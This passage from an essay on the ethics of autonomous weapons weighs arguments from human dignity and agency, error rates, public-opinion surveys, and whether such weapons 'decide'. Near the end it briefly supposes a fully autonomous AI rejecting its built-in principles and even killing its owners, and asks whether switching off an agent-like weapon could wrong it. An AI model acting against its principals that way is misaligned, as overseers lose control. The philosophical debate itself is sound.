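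In a 2012 article that Sharkey summarises, Asaro argues from the law of war. He thinks its rules, unlike those of chess, have to be interpreted. For example, a civilian becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in the fighting, and the ICRC's guidance sets three tests for this. The act must be harmful enough, cause the harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. It is debatable whether a farmer who shows a tank crew where to ford a stream meets these tests. Asaro compares deciding such cases to the work of a court, which has to weigh the evidence, consider other interpretations of it and reach an informed opinion. He concludes that people have a duty not to let unsupervised machines start the use of lethal force, and he wants the law to state that taking a life requires a considered human judgement. This duty corresponds to something like a right of the person targeted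 to be judged by a human.

Heyns is less demanding and wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. He allows that humans may keep meaningful control even if they only program the weapon and have a real chance to override it. In one of his examples, an enemy leader is in a building with civilians. An air strike would flatten the building, while a small autonomous weapon could enter and attack only him. Heyns thinks using the autonomous weapon could be acceptable, because a human has identified the man and the weapon strikes soon afterwards in a confined space.

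This is sensible, but it weakens his argument. If the wrong is that nobody considered this particular person, thinking carefully about tanks in general an hour before launch does not correct it, because nobody has yet considered the crew eating lunch beside their tank. If general thought is enough, a conscientious commander has already done it, and the crew have no grounds for complaint. Asaro's stricter rule avoids this problem but would forbid much ordinary shelling.

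### Respect for an enemy

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow argues that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but that such targeting would still be wrong because soldiers owe respect even to the people they are trying to kill. He takes this idea from Thomas Nagel, who held in 1972 that violence in war can be justified only if it remains a relation between persons. A soldier who shoots at an enemy is responding to somebody who is fighting him. Sparrow thinks this relation is missing when a robot does the killing.

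The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* gives a shorter argument. If it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat persons. This can't be right as stated, because a traffic light is a mere means and nobody feels degraded when it makes them wait. The argument must also take into account how serious the decision is.

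Sparrow saw a problem with his argument, whose strongest form requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the munition is only the commander's means of killing, she has the relation to the crew that Nagel describes, though at a distance, and it is less clear what is missing. Sparrow falls back on the claim that respect depends partly on convention, and that people widely regard these weapons as disrespectful. Convention can matter a great deal. Armies bury enemy dead in different ways, but using a corpse for target practice is wrong everywhere. Still, conventions change, and this version of the objection would lose its force if people got used to autonomous weapons.

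*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. It adds that if an army may send soldiers on a mission, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, sending the machines is consistent with respect as most people understand it. That seems right about the civilians, but the argument is weaker for the crew, whom the army intends to kill either way.

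Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, presents the most uncompromising version of the argument from dignity. The two groups, which campaign for a treaty, hold that the objection would stand even if autonomous weapons never made a mistake. They give three reasons. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what its loss means. It has no compassion, which they consider a strong natural restraint on killing. And its developers reduce future victims to data points long before any attack, so nobody considers the value of a particular life, either then or during the attack.

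A munition's lack of understanding, like its inability to act for reasons, matters only if the munition has taken over a job that calls for understanding. The argument about compassion is about how many people survive. The third reason is the most distinctive because it concerns what people do to other people. An engineer who writes a profile of heat, weight and gait so that a weapon will kill whoever matches it has adopted an attitude toward strangers that a gunsmith has not.

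### Surrender, pleading and looking harmless

In war, a soldier who clearly surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Combatants therefore have some power over whether they live, because they can choose to surrender. This power is the clearest example of autonomy that autonomous weapons might take from the people they attack.

Suppose the crew of a tank in the commander's square climb out and raise their hands. The tank still matches the munition's stored description, so the munition dives. Or suppose the crew reach the commander by radio and she accepts their surrender, but jamming has cut her link to the munitions. The munition may then kill them even though a human being has recognised them, judged their case and decided to spare them. Engineers could train a munition to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but a signal simple enough for the software to recognise reliably would also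 be easy to abuse, and every crew in the square might soon display it to avoid attack. Faking surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but a human gunner who suspects a trick can at least wait and watch.

A person facing a human enemy can also plead. Heyns says that the target of a machine has no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He concedes that most targets in modern war have no real chance of doing so, but he thinks the hope matters and that autonomous weapons would end it. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a crippled American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. The story shows that such hopes are sometimes fulfilled, but soldiers under bombardment in a trench have no more chance to plead than soldiers under a loitering munition.

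Finally, a human enemy may notice that somebody is harmless. Sharkey repeats two examples from the roboticist Noel Sharkey: a human can tell that insurgents are burying their dead, or that children carrying rifles are doing so under duress. Heyns mentions a hunter with a gun, but he also describes a case in which a harmless person could be safer facing a robot. A soldier who meets a stranger and fears for his life may shoot at once, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Mistakes about who is harmless are mostly failures of accuracy, which engineers can reduce, and they don't show that a perfectly accurate machine would still wrong anyone.

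### Why a machine is worse than a shell

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has made this objection most forcefully. According to Sharkey, he thinks that writers on autonomous weapons inflate the term "dignity" by applying it to the human species when it belongs to individuals, stretching it to cover the whole of morality, or using it to express disgust. In his account, dignity consists of a few individual rights, including the rights not to suffer severe humiliation, to have a minimum of freedom, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

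Birnbacher then asks whose rights on this list the weapons would violate. He sets soldiers aside, because they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. Civilians might live for months in dread of machines that they cannot predict or understand and that only the other side has. Birnbacher accepts that such mental pain can violate dignity, much as torture does, but remotely piloted drones and missiles can cause the same dread. He does not accept that having a machine make the choice instead of a person is demeaning in itself.

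A blunter version of the objection is that the victim is equally dead whoever launched the missile. Heyns answers that people have to live with the knowledge of how they may die, and that the end of a life affects its meaning. International law bans some methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it allows the death penalty. But Heyns admits in a footnote that in war the method would be the same, since the same rocket would be used. The only difference is how the target was selected, which the victim may never find out. This difference seems unlikely to make the death itself worse.

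The wrong, if there is one, must therefore lie in how the person is treated, not in what she experiences. People can wrong someone who never learns of it, for instance by reading her diary. But an officer who shells a map square gives the people in it no more attention than the commander does. Defenders of the argument from dignity can accept, as Leveringhaus does for his own argument, that it counts against such shelling too. Or they can say that a shell doesn't select anybody, whereas a munition that hunts people on foot picks someone out and attacks her because she matches a profile. On this second answer, the insult lies in singling a person out while treating her as an instance of a pattern. This captures what is repellent about the comparison with vermin, but it is a weak reason for a prohibition if the alternative is to kill more people less selectively.

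Heyns also replies that dignity can outweigh safety, since human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives and limits mass surveillance even where it would stop terrorists. But almost everyone agrees that torture does its victim a terrible wrong, and they argue only about whether anything could justify it. With autonomous weapons, people dispute whether the person targeted is wronged at all.

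Another objection is that a machine can't deprive combatants of a say over their deaths, because no enemy asks their permission anyway. But combatants can surrender, so they do have some say. Even when an enemy may lawfully kill a soldier, the law limits how he may do it. States have banned poison gas and blinding lasers, for example. These bans are meant to prevent suffering, so they don't prove that a degrading process is also wrong, but they do show that lawful targets still have some claims. Birnbacher's remark about opting out doesn't help much either, since conscripts usually can't opt out.

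### Whether a ban should rest on dignity

Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity in several senses of the term, and she wants a ban, but she thinks dignity is the wrong basis for one. People disagree about whether dignity is a right or the foundation of all rights, and its content varies between cultures and periods. Autonomous weapons are also not unique in degrading people, since chemical weapons and war in general do so too. She would rather rely on several arguments together. She finds most convincing the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that there is no good reason to expect engineers will ever give them the understanding of human behaviour this requires.

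The political scientists Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that campaigners should put dignity first. They reason that calling the weapons unlawful because they can't distinguish civilians from combatants implies that weapons able to do so would be acceptable.

Each side correctly identifies a weakness in the other's argument. The argument Sharkey prefers is strong where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians, but it is already weak where the targets are tanks in open country. An argument from dignity would survive any improvement in the technology, but it will not persuade anyone who doesn't already feel its force. Of Sharkey's two complaints about dignity, vagueness is the less serious. "Excessive" civilian harm is also a vague notion, yet lawyers apply it all the time, and the German court decided the airliner case partly on dignity. The African Charter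 on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly states a right to dignity, though the European Convention on Human Rights does not. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta adds that the related notion of humanity has long shaped international law, and connects it with ubuntu, the southern African idea that people are persons through one another. The complaint that dignity does not single out autonomous weapons is harder to answer, because the same argument can be made against a shell.

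### Objects, people and the police

An attack on an unattended radar far from any people wrongs nobody in this way. Heyns limits his argument to force against human beings, and the ICRC thinks that concerns about dignity are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, August 2026) calls for a treaty that makes a similar distinction, banning autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limiting the rest. Owuamanam fears that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. This is a serious worry, but it applies to most advanced weapons.

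Crewed tanks are an intermediate case. Human Rights Watch's complaint about data points doesn't quite fit them, because nobody has profiled the crew's bodies, but Heyns's complaint that no one considered the crew does. He thinks it applies even more clearly to bystanders, who die without having been anybody's target. His argument therefore covers crewed tanks, as the argument from human agency does. There is still one good reason to treat weapons aimed at people as worse. A crew who fear the munitions can abandon the tank and run, and the munitions will not follow them. A soldier whose own body is the target can't escape this way, so if the weapon can't recognise surrender, she can't save herself by giving up the fight.

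The view is strongest outside war. Pop's post for the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), quotes Heyns as calling the use of such weapons in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Police officers may not kill people for belonging to a category. Under UN principles of 1990, they may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, so the law already entitles a suspect, unlike a combatant, to a judgement about her own case. The comparison with the mandatory death penalty therefore fits a suspect well, although it fitted tank crews badly.

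Human Rights Watch warns that a person confronted by a machine may not know how to behave, and that the machine may register her fear as a threat, whereas an officer could try to calm her. A machine might also misread protesters who wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons, or a peaceful crowd that pushes and shoves. Such mistakes might be more common for some groups than for others. In one study of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, the error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women it was over 20 per cent in one program and over 34 per cent in the other two. The study did not test weapons, and newer software may do better, but it shows how whether a machine classifies a person as a threat could depend on her skin colour.

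The UN Human Rights Committee stated in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly, but the talks in Geneva have focused on armed conflict. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing. Anyone who accepts the argument from dignity has reason to agree, because a treaty limited to war would leave out people targeted by police, who have the strongest claim to have a human decide whether to use force against them.

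## The view that results and law matter more than who decides

The arguments from human agency, delegation and dignity all treat how a target is chosen as important in itself. Other writers think this matters much less than whether the attack is lawful and how many innocent people it kills. On their view, the commander should send the ten loitering munitions if they are less likely than human gunners to hit the farmer near the tank, and hold them back if they are more likely to.

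### A principle made for users, patients and citizens

People who hold this view can fairly say that the principle of autonomy in AI guidelines does not conflict with it. The principle comes from medical ethics and mostly protects patients, users and citizens, who can consent or refuse and whose choice the stronger party should respect. An army has no such relationship with an enemy tank crew, because it attacks them to stop them from doing what they want.

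If the principle were extended to everyone a weapon affects, including the crews, the farmers and the gunner, it would tend to favour whichever weapon left the most people alive, because death ends a person's agency. Respect for autonomy would then be a reason to use the munitions if they killed fewer farmers than the gunner would. To conclude the opposite, one would have to hold that the gunner's use of her own judgement outweighs the lives she would take by mistake, and the guidelines' principles of autonomy do not include that claim.

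War also has its own rules, which diplomats wrote knowing that the people in danger had not consented to the risk. Attackers must take feasible precautions, including choosing means that limit harm to civilians. If the commander has both gunners and munitions, and the munitions would harm fewer civilians, this duty gives her a legal reason to use them. *Warfare* records an objection from criminal law that a machine has no guilty mind, so the threat of punishment cannot make it behave responsibly. But a human operator decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for punishment than the machine.

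This argument is strong against anyone who cites the guidelines as settling the matter. It is weaker against Leveringhaus and Heyns, who defend the importance of a human decision on other grounds. The law does not clearly favour either side, because states still disagree about whether it already requires a human to judge each attack.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the claim that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he gave six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It may have better sensors than a person, and can combine information from many sources faster. Engineers can build it without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. It can also be free of "scenario fulfilment", the tendency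 of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report any crimes it observed, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking somebody unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. *Warfare* says the other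 45 and 60 per cent would not report him, but some of them may have been unsure.

The report supports the claim that anger makes soldiers dangerous. It does not show how often they kill unlawfully, because kicking a man is very different from shooting him, and it contains no evidence about machines. Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge and recklessness, and argues that AI has no such motives. But some reasons on his list are government policies, such as punishing a population, and obedient machines would make those policies easier to carry out.

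Some of Arkin's evidence also points the other way. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. He takes this to show how hard it is to make people fight. Leveringhaus considers the same reluctance valuable and thinks machines would remove it. If the figures are even roughly right, machines could reduce unlawful killing while greatly increasing lawful killing.

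Arkin's later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, is more cautious than his reputation might suggest. He thought machines would eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He wanted them to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, and thought they were better suited to wars between states than to counterinsurgency. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. If machines did prove better, he thought there might be a moral duty to use them, comparing this to Human Rights Watch's insistence on precision-guided weapons in cities.

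### Acceptable risk

Arkin's argument depends on adding up lives, and many philosophers deny that saving more people always justifies endangering others. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without assuming that it does. Their main idea is the "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that an engineered system ought to have. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame. If it was built to carry five tons and collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to build a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

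For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would have to stay within the stated conditions of use. Simpson and Müller accept that some innocent people might still die without anyone being to blame. They mention a possible robot that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and deny that such a weapon would create the responsibility gap Sparrow described. They argue that anyone who hands a lethal task to something not fully competent to do it is responsible for what follows, just as the warlord Joseph Kony is responsible for killings by the children he armed.

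One objection is that the army using the weapons would save its own soldiers by shifting danger onto the other side's civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller answer with examples, partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
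| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe to make the rest safer. Lenman's "Precaution Thesis" rules this out, because it requires anyone who imposes a risk to justify it to each person affected. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. Policy H would be fairer than G, but no autonomous weapon could achieve it, because the side that sends machines removes its soldiers from danger altogether. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G. They use r1 for the risk of wrongful death that enemy civilians already face from human soldiers, and r2 for the risk from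 a force that includes machines. If r2 is lower than r1, the civilians gain as well.

They therefore require that the machines make r2 lower than r1, and that r2 be as low as is technologically feasible. If an operator who checks each target would catch some of the munitions' mistakes, and the radio link allows it, munitions used without her fail the second requirement. The view could then require a human decision, though only because it saves lives.

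The comparison also depends on how often an army attacks. Leveringhaus mentions the hypothesis that precision weapons have made armies reckless, because armies trust the technology and use it in crowded places where accidents are bound to happen. If the munitions halve the danger to civilians in each attack but the army attacks three times as often, the total danger rises by half. A fair estimate of r2 has to include attacks that would not have happened without the machines.

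### Sparing the people who fight

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also appeal to the autonomy of their own soldiers. A dead soldier has no agency, and one who has had a breakdown may have very little. Arkin reports that a third of Israeli casualties in the 1973 war were psychiatric, and that 115 American soldiers killed themselves in 2007. The Blog of the APA post adds that young adults now bear much of the moral burden of their country's wars. Being culpable for a wrongful death is bad for the person who is culpable. With autonomous weapons, responsibility for mistakes would sometimes fall on the operator and sometimes on a defence contractor.

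The point about trauma is plausible, though somebody still has to launch the weapons and may later learn who was killed. The point about guilt is less attractive, because spreading the blame for a farmer's death may relieve a nineteen-year-old gunner but could also mean that nobody feels personally obliged to prevent the next death.

Simpson and Müller also reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to reduce the danger to its own troops. Suppose the commander could send a patrol to look at each vehicle up close, at great risk to the patrol. If the patrol would be safer for the farmers than the munitions, then under Simpson and Müller's conditions she could not use the munitions merely to protect her soldiers.

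### How often the weapons attack the wrong thing

Whether r2 is lower than r1 is a factual question that depends on how often machines and humans attack the wrong people or objects on similar missions. Simpson and Müller wrote in 2015 that scientists and technologists in the debate were mostly defending, or simply asserting, their best estimates. Arkin expected machines to do better than soldiers, while Noel Sharkey expected them to do worse. Arkin and his laboratory built a prototype system and tested it in simulation.

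In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues mention several incidents in which the highly automated Patriot missile defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. The Vincennes is a comparable case of human error. Such accidents show that both machines and people make these mistakes, but not how often. Rosendorf and colleagues also wrote that no technology could yet tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as people can. That may already be out of date for recognising tanks, but recognising a crew who want to surrender is much harder.

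Recent wars have made the question more urgent. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, describe autonomous drones and ground robots as giving Ukraine a tactical advantage in its defence against Russia. They also cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time in 2026, and reports of civilian casualties there. Neither tactical advantage nor the number of targets struck measures how often a weapon makes mistakes. A drone might be useful because it keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio link, even if it chooses targets less accurately than a pilot would. The reports about Iran concern software that helped to select targets, so even a count of its mistakes would not settle how accurate autonomous weapons are.

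A maker's claim may also measure something other than the danger to civilians. If a company reports that its munition hits 95 per cent of the tanks it aims at, a general can use that figure, but a farmer can learn very little from it about his own risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software recognises 95 of every 100 tanks and mistakes one of every 100 farm vehicles for a tank. In a square with ten tanks and 200 farm vehicles, it will on average select 9.5 tanks and two farm vehicles, so about one target in six will be wrong. In a desert with ten tanks and two farm vehicles, only about one in 500 will be. A munition that does very well on a test range could therefore do very badly at harvest time, when many farm vehicles are in use.

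A trustworthy test would therefore have to report how many harmless objects the weapon encountered and take place in surroundings like those where the army plans to use it. Someone other than the seller should run the test, and human crews with similar sensors should face the same scenes. Without the human results, a low error rate doesn't show that the weapon makes fewer errors than human crews would.

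### Whether people object in principle

Surveys have regularly found that most people oppose autonomous weapons, but have not established whether they would still object if the weapons worked well. In Charli Carpenter's survey, about 55 per cent of American adults were opposed. Opposition in Ipsos polling was 56 per cent in 2017 and about 61 per cent across the countries covered by later polls for Human Rights Watch. Opponents gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. In one survey, 42 per cent of opponents worried about malfunctions, and in the 2020 Ipsos poll, 53 per cent of opponents thought the weapons would be unaccountable. Rosendorf and colleagues add that such polls often give no context, so some respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of war.

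Experiments can do better by giving different respondents different information. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition weakened substantially when respondents read that autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives. According to Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the experiment had no condition in which the weapons were worse. It therefore could not show how much opposition would rise if respondents read that they were.

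Rosendorf and colleagues gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story in which a commander in a UN-mandated operation against insurgents had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in whether the story mentioned who would be responsible for civilian deaths. When the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target, support for it rose quickly and significantly. They found no sign that naming a responsible commander reduced opposition to the autonomous drone, and only limited evidence, from a follow-up survey, that concern about human dignity increased opposition.

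Rosendorf and three colleagues later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of mistakes changed opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

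These results suggest that much of the opposition depends on people expecting autonomous weapons to make mistakes. But respondents had to accept the stated risks as fact, which nobody could do with a real weapon. Someone who reluctantly picks the safer of two drones may still think it wrong to let a machine choose targets.

Jungherr and colleagues tried to measure principled opposition separately. In January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses included finding supply routes in satellite images, suggesting targets for air strikes, and a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last of these was the least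 popular in every country. Even so, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

They measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Agreement with these statements had almost no association with support across all six uses together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where zero means none), and the coefficient was −0.17 for the fully autonomous lethal system. A belief that AI benefits society was a far better predictor of support, at 0.63 for the six uses together and 0.74 for the lethal system.

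Principled opposition therefore seems to be real but narrow. The survey did not ask how people would feel about weapons that made fewer mistakes, so it cannot show how many objections depend on results. A respondent may also call these weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill civilians, which would make her objection less principled than it looks. But the question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues think a question about an offensive one would probably have shown a stronger link with principle. They also cite Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, who found that some opposition reflects moral conviction and some depends on expected outcomes.

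### The Martens Clause and public conscience

Opinion polls have some legal relevance because the Martens Clause appeals to the public conscience where no treaty covers a case. A modern version of the clause appears in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Campaigners argue that polls show the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons, so using them would violate the clause even without a new treaty. This argument can have influence whatever its legal force, because public conscience has helped drive talks on banning other weapons, as Rosendorf and colleagues note.

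The appeal to public conscience has several weaknesses as a legal argument. Existing treaties already regulate attacks with every kind of weapon, so it is debatable whether they leave a gap for the clause to fill. Polls record quick answers to short questions, whereas a dictate of conscience is presumably a view people would hold after reflection. The experiments also create a problem for campaigners. If a slightly lower error rate persuades much of the public to accept autonomous weapons, a government with accurate ones could one day cite the public conscience to defend them.

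Opinion is weaker still as evidence of what is right. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can kill without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus warns that such statements may rely on a "yuck factor". This is a poor guide to ethics because people can be disgusted by harmless things and unmoved by serious wrongs. Most people also know little about military technology, and the nine-country survey suggests that they judge it partly by their view of AI in general. Liking a chatbot is not a good reason to think that machines should be allowed to choose whom to kill. The survey also left out Ukraine and other active war zones, where people have the most experience of these weapons. Either objection or approval would deserve more weight if people still held that view after learning the facts in detail.

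### Why a better average may not be enough

A critic can accept that results matter a great deal and still deny that a better average justifies every way of deciding who dies. Simpson and Müller's reasoning supports part of this reply. Suppose 1,000 civilians live in the commander's square, and human gunners would expose each of them to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The munitions reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 for the 900 who travel on foot. But they sometimes mistake tractors for tanks, which raises the risk to 1 in 200 for the 100 who drive tractors. Expected deaths fall from 1 to about 0.6, but the drivers face five times the risk they would face from human gunners.

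This has the same structure as policy F, which Simpson and Müller agree is wrong. To satisfy the Precaution Thesis, r2 must be lower than r1 for the tractor drivers as well as for civilians on average. Errors can also cluster in time, because ten munitions with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, before anybody can correct it, whereas ten gunners will probably make different ones.

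The way a weapon chooses targets can be wrong even if everyone becomes safer. Munitions might endanger nobody more than human gunners would, but their maker might have programmed them to look first for tanks with the markings of a regiment recruited from an ethnic minority. That programming would be vile even if all the tanks were lawful targets and the minority's soldiers were safer than they would have been under human fire.

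The rule in that case, though, is wrong because of the contempt behind it, and a munition that simply strikes the nearest tank expresses no contempt for anyone. The critic still has to show that the absence of a human decision is a wrong in its own right, which is the claim made in the argument from dignity. She also has to accept that if reliable tests showed that gunners would kill five farmers where the munitions would kill two, insisting on gunners would mean three more deaths. Even then, the farmers would not receive a considered human judgement, because a gunner who kills a farmer by mistake thinks she is shooting at a tank. Her judgement might instead benefit the tank crews, whom she could recognise and decide to spare.

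## Does an autonomous weapon decide anything?

The simplest argument from human autonomy to a ban on machines that kill assumes that an autonomous weapon makes the decision to kill in place of a human being. Many people dispute this premise, and governments contradict one another about it in the official texts that Taddeo and Blanchard collected. Israel said in 2018 that nobody should regard such weapons as "deciding" anything, because humans always decide. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals". The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* describes weapons that make "kill–no–kill decisions".

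Part of the disagreement is about what "decide" means. In a thin sense, a munition decides which tank it hits, just as a sieve decides which stones fall through. A judge deciding a case does more, because she weighs reasons, could have reached another conclusion and has to defend the one she reached. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reserve the word for something like the judge's kind of deciding. They treat it as settled that machines, at least so far, only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law.

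### Robillard's dilemma

Michael Robillard uses a similar point against critics of these weapons. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that their view is incoherent because it treats the weapon as making genuine decisions but not as responsible for them. He thinks anything able to decide, in the full sense, to kill someone could also be responsible for it. In his view, the weapon is either a genuine agent or not an agent at all, with nothing in between.

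Robillard regards an autonomous weapon that is not an agent as a social institution in physical form. In his Oxford Uehiro Centre post, he compares it to an office building full of workers who follow a collective procedure, and says it makes no moral difference whether people or software carry out the procedure. Engineers decided what counts as a tank, officials bought the munitions, and the commander sent ten of them to her square. On this view, the munitions make no decisions of their own. If they kill a farmer, whoever knew or should have known that this might happen is to blame, and if nobody could have foreseen it, his death was an accident.

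If an autonomous weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility for what it does, but it may also have rights or interests. Switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight people's wars could then be seriously wrong. Few critics of autonomous weapons would accept this conclusion, since they usually insist that a machine cannot understand what killing means.

The office comparison supports Robillard less than it seems to. A clerk comparing photographs from the square with a description of a tank might notice that the crew are sitting on the grass eating lunch, and telephone the commander. Robillard could reply that someone might organise the office so that one clerk measures lengths, another adds up scores, and nobody sees a whole picture. That office would be much like the software, but it would be an alarming way to choose whom to kill, because nobody in it ever considers a whole case.

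Critics can also reject Robillard's dilemma. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a related complaint in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics treat the weapon too much like a person, when humans determine which kinds of people and objects it will attack. Schwarz and Renic reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that critics can oppose such a weapon without thinking it decides as a human does. They object that it fills a role that used to depend on human judgement. A critic can say, without claiming that the munition decides anything, that nobody now exercises this judgement about a particular tank, so Robillard's charge of incoherence does not apply.

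### Acting autonomously and having autonomy

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes an AI that acts autonomously from an AI that has autonomy. An AI acts autonomously if it runs without oversight inside a framework people gave it. Bellaby considers such an AI an extension of its operators, however complicated its calculations, and they remain responsible for what it does. An AI with autonomy could examine every principle it started with and reject any of them, including the principle that human beings matter most. Unlike an AI that only acts autonomously, a soldier can always refuse an order, whatever his training.

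Bellaby thinks an AI with autonomy would make a useless weapon. If it judged impartially, it might find no reason to prefer its own side, or it might conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm overall. The premise that the machine takes the decision would clearly be true of such a weapon, but no commander could rely on the weapon. Armies want weapons that stay within their instructions, and the premise is false of those weapons if "decision" means what it means for a judge. In 2021 Bellaby also considered an AI with autonomy very far off, but this argument would hold even if it were close.

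Bellaby's standard for machines is very demanding, though. Hardly any soldier has re-examined every principle he grew up with, yet people still say that he decides to fire. A machine might also fall well short of the standard and still come closer to deciding than a sieve does. Lundgren and Wood recommend treating autonomy as a sliding scale from mechanical devices to full moral agents. If they are right, Robillard's choice between an institution and an agent may be too stark for some future machines. It fits the commander's munitions well enough, because they only compare what their sensors detect with a description of a tank.

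### Choices that nobody made in advance

Learning systems make it harder to say that people have already made all the choices. Bellaby describes these systems' responses to new cases as guesses that are made "in the spaces between the AI's code" and become less reliable as the cases become less like the training examples. Suppose the software mistakes a combine harvester for a tank because the long pipe that unloads the grain looks like a gun. Neither the engineers nor the commander chose harvesters as targets.

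Robillard concedes that something about a machine's learning algorithms might make its decisions truly its own, and says it would then be an agent. But learning alone does not seem to be enough, since a spam filter learns from examples and nobody thinks it is an agent. The attack on the harvester is better described as a mistake that follows from a procedure. Robillard can accept this, since he says that collective projects generally have blind spots and produce results their members did not intend. But he cannot then also say that the weapon only carries out choices people have already made, because the procedure they chose may produce results that nobody chose.

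An unexpected setting can have the same effect without any learning. In *Ethical discourses on autonomous weapon systems*, Phillips (2025) describes an accident near Karbala in Iraq on 2 April 2003. An American Patriot air defence system registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, presumably because overlapping radars had interfered with one another. The Patriot's interceptors found no missile, activated their seekers, locked on to a nearby US Navy Hornet fighter and killed its pilot. Nobody had decided to attack the Hornet, and it would be far-fetched to say that the interceptors had.

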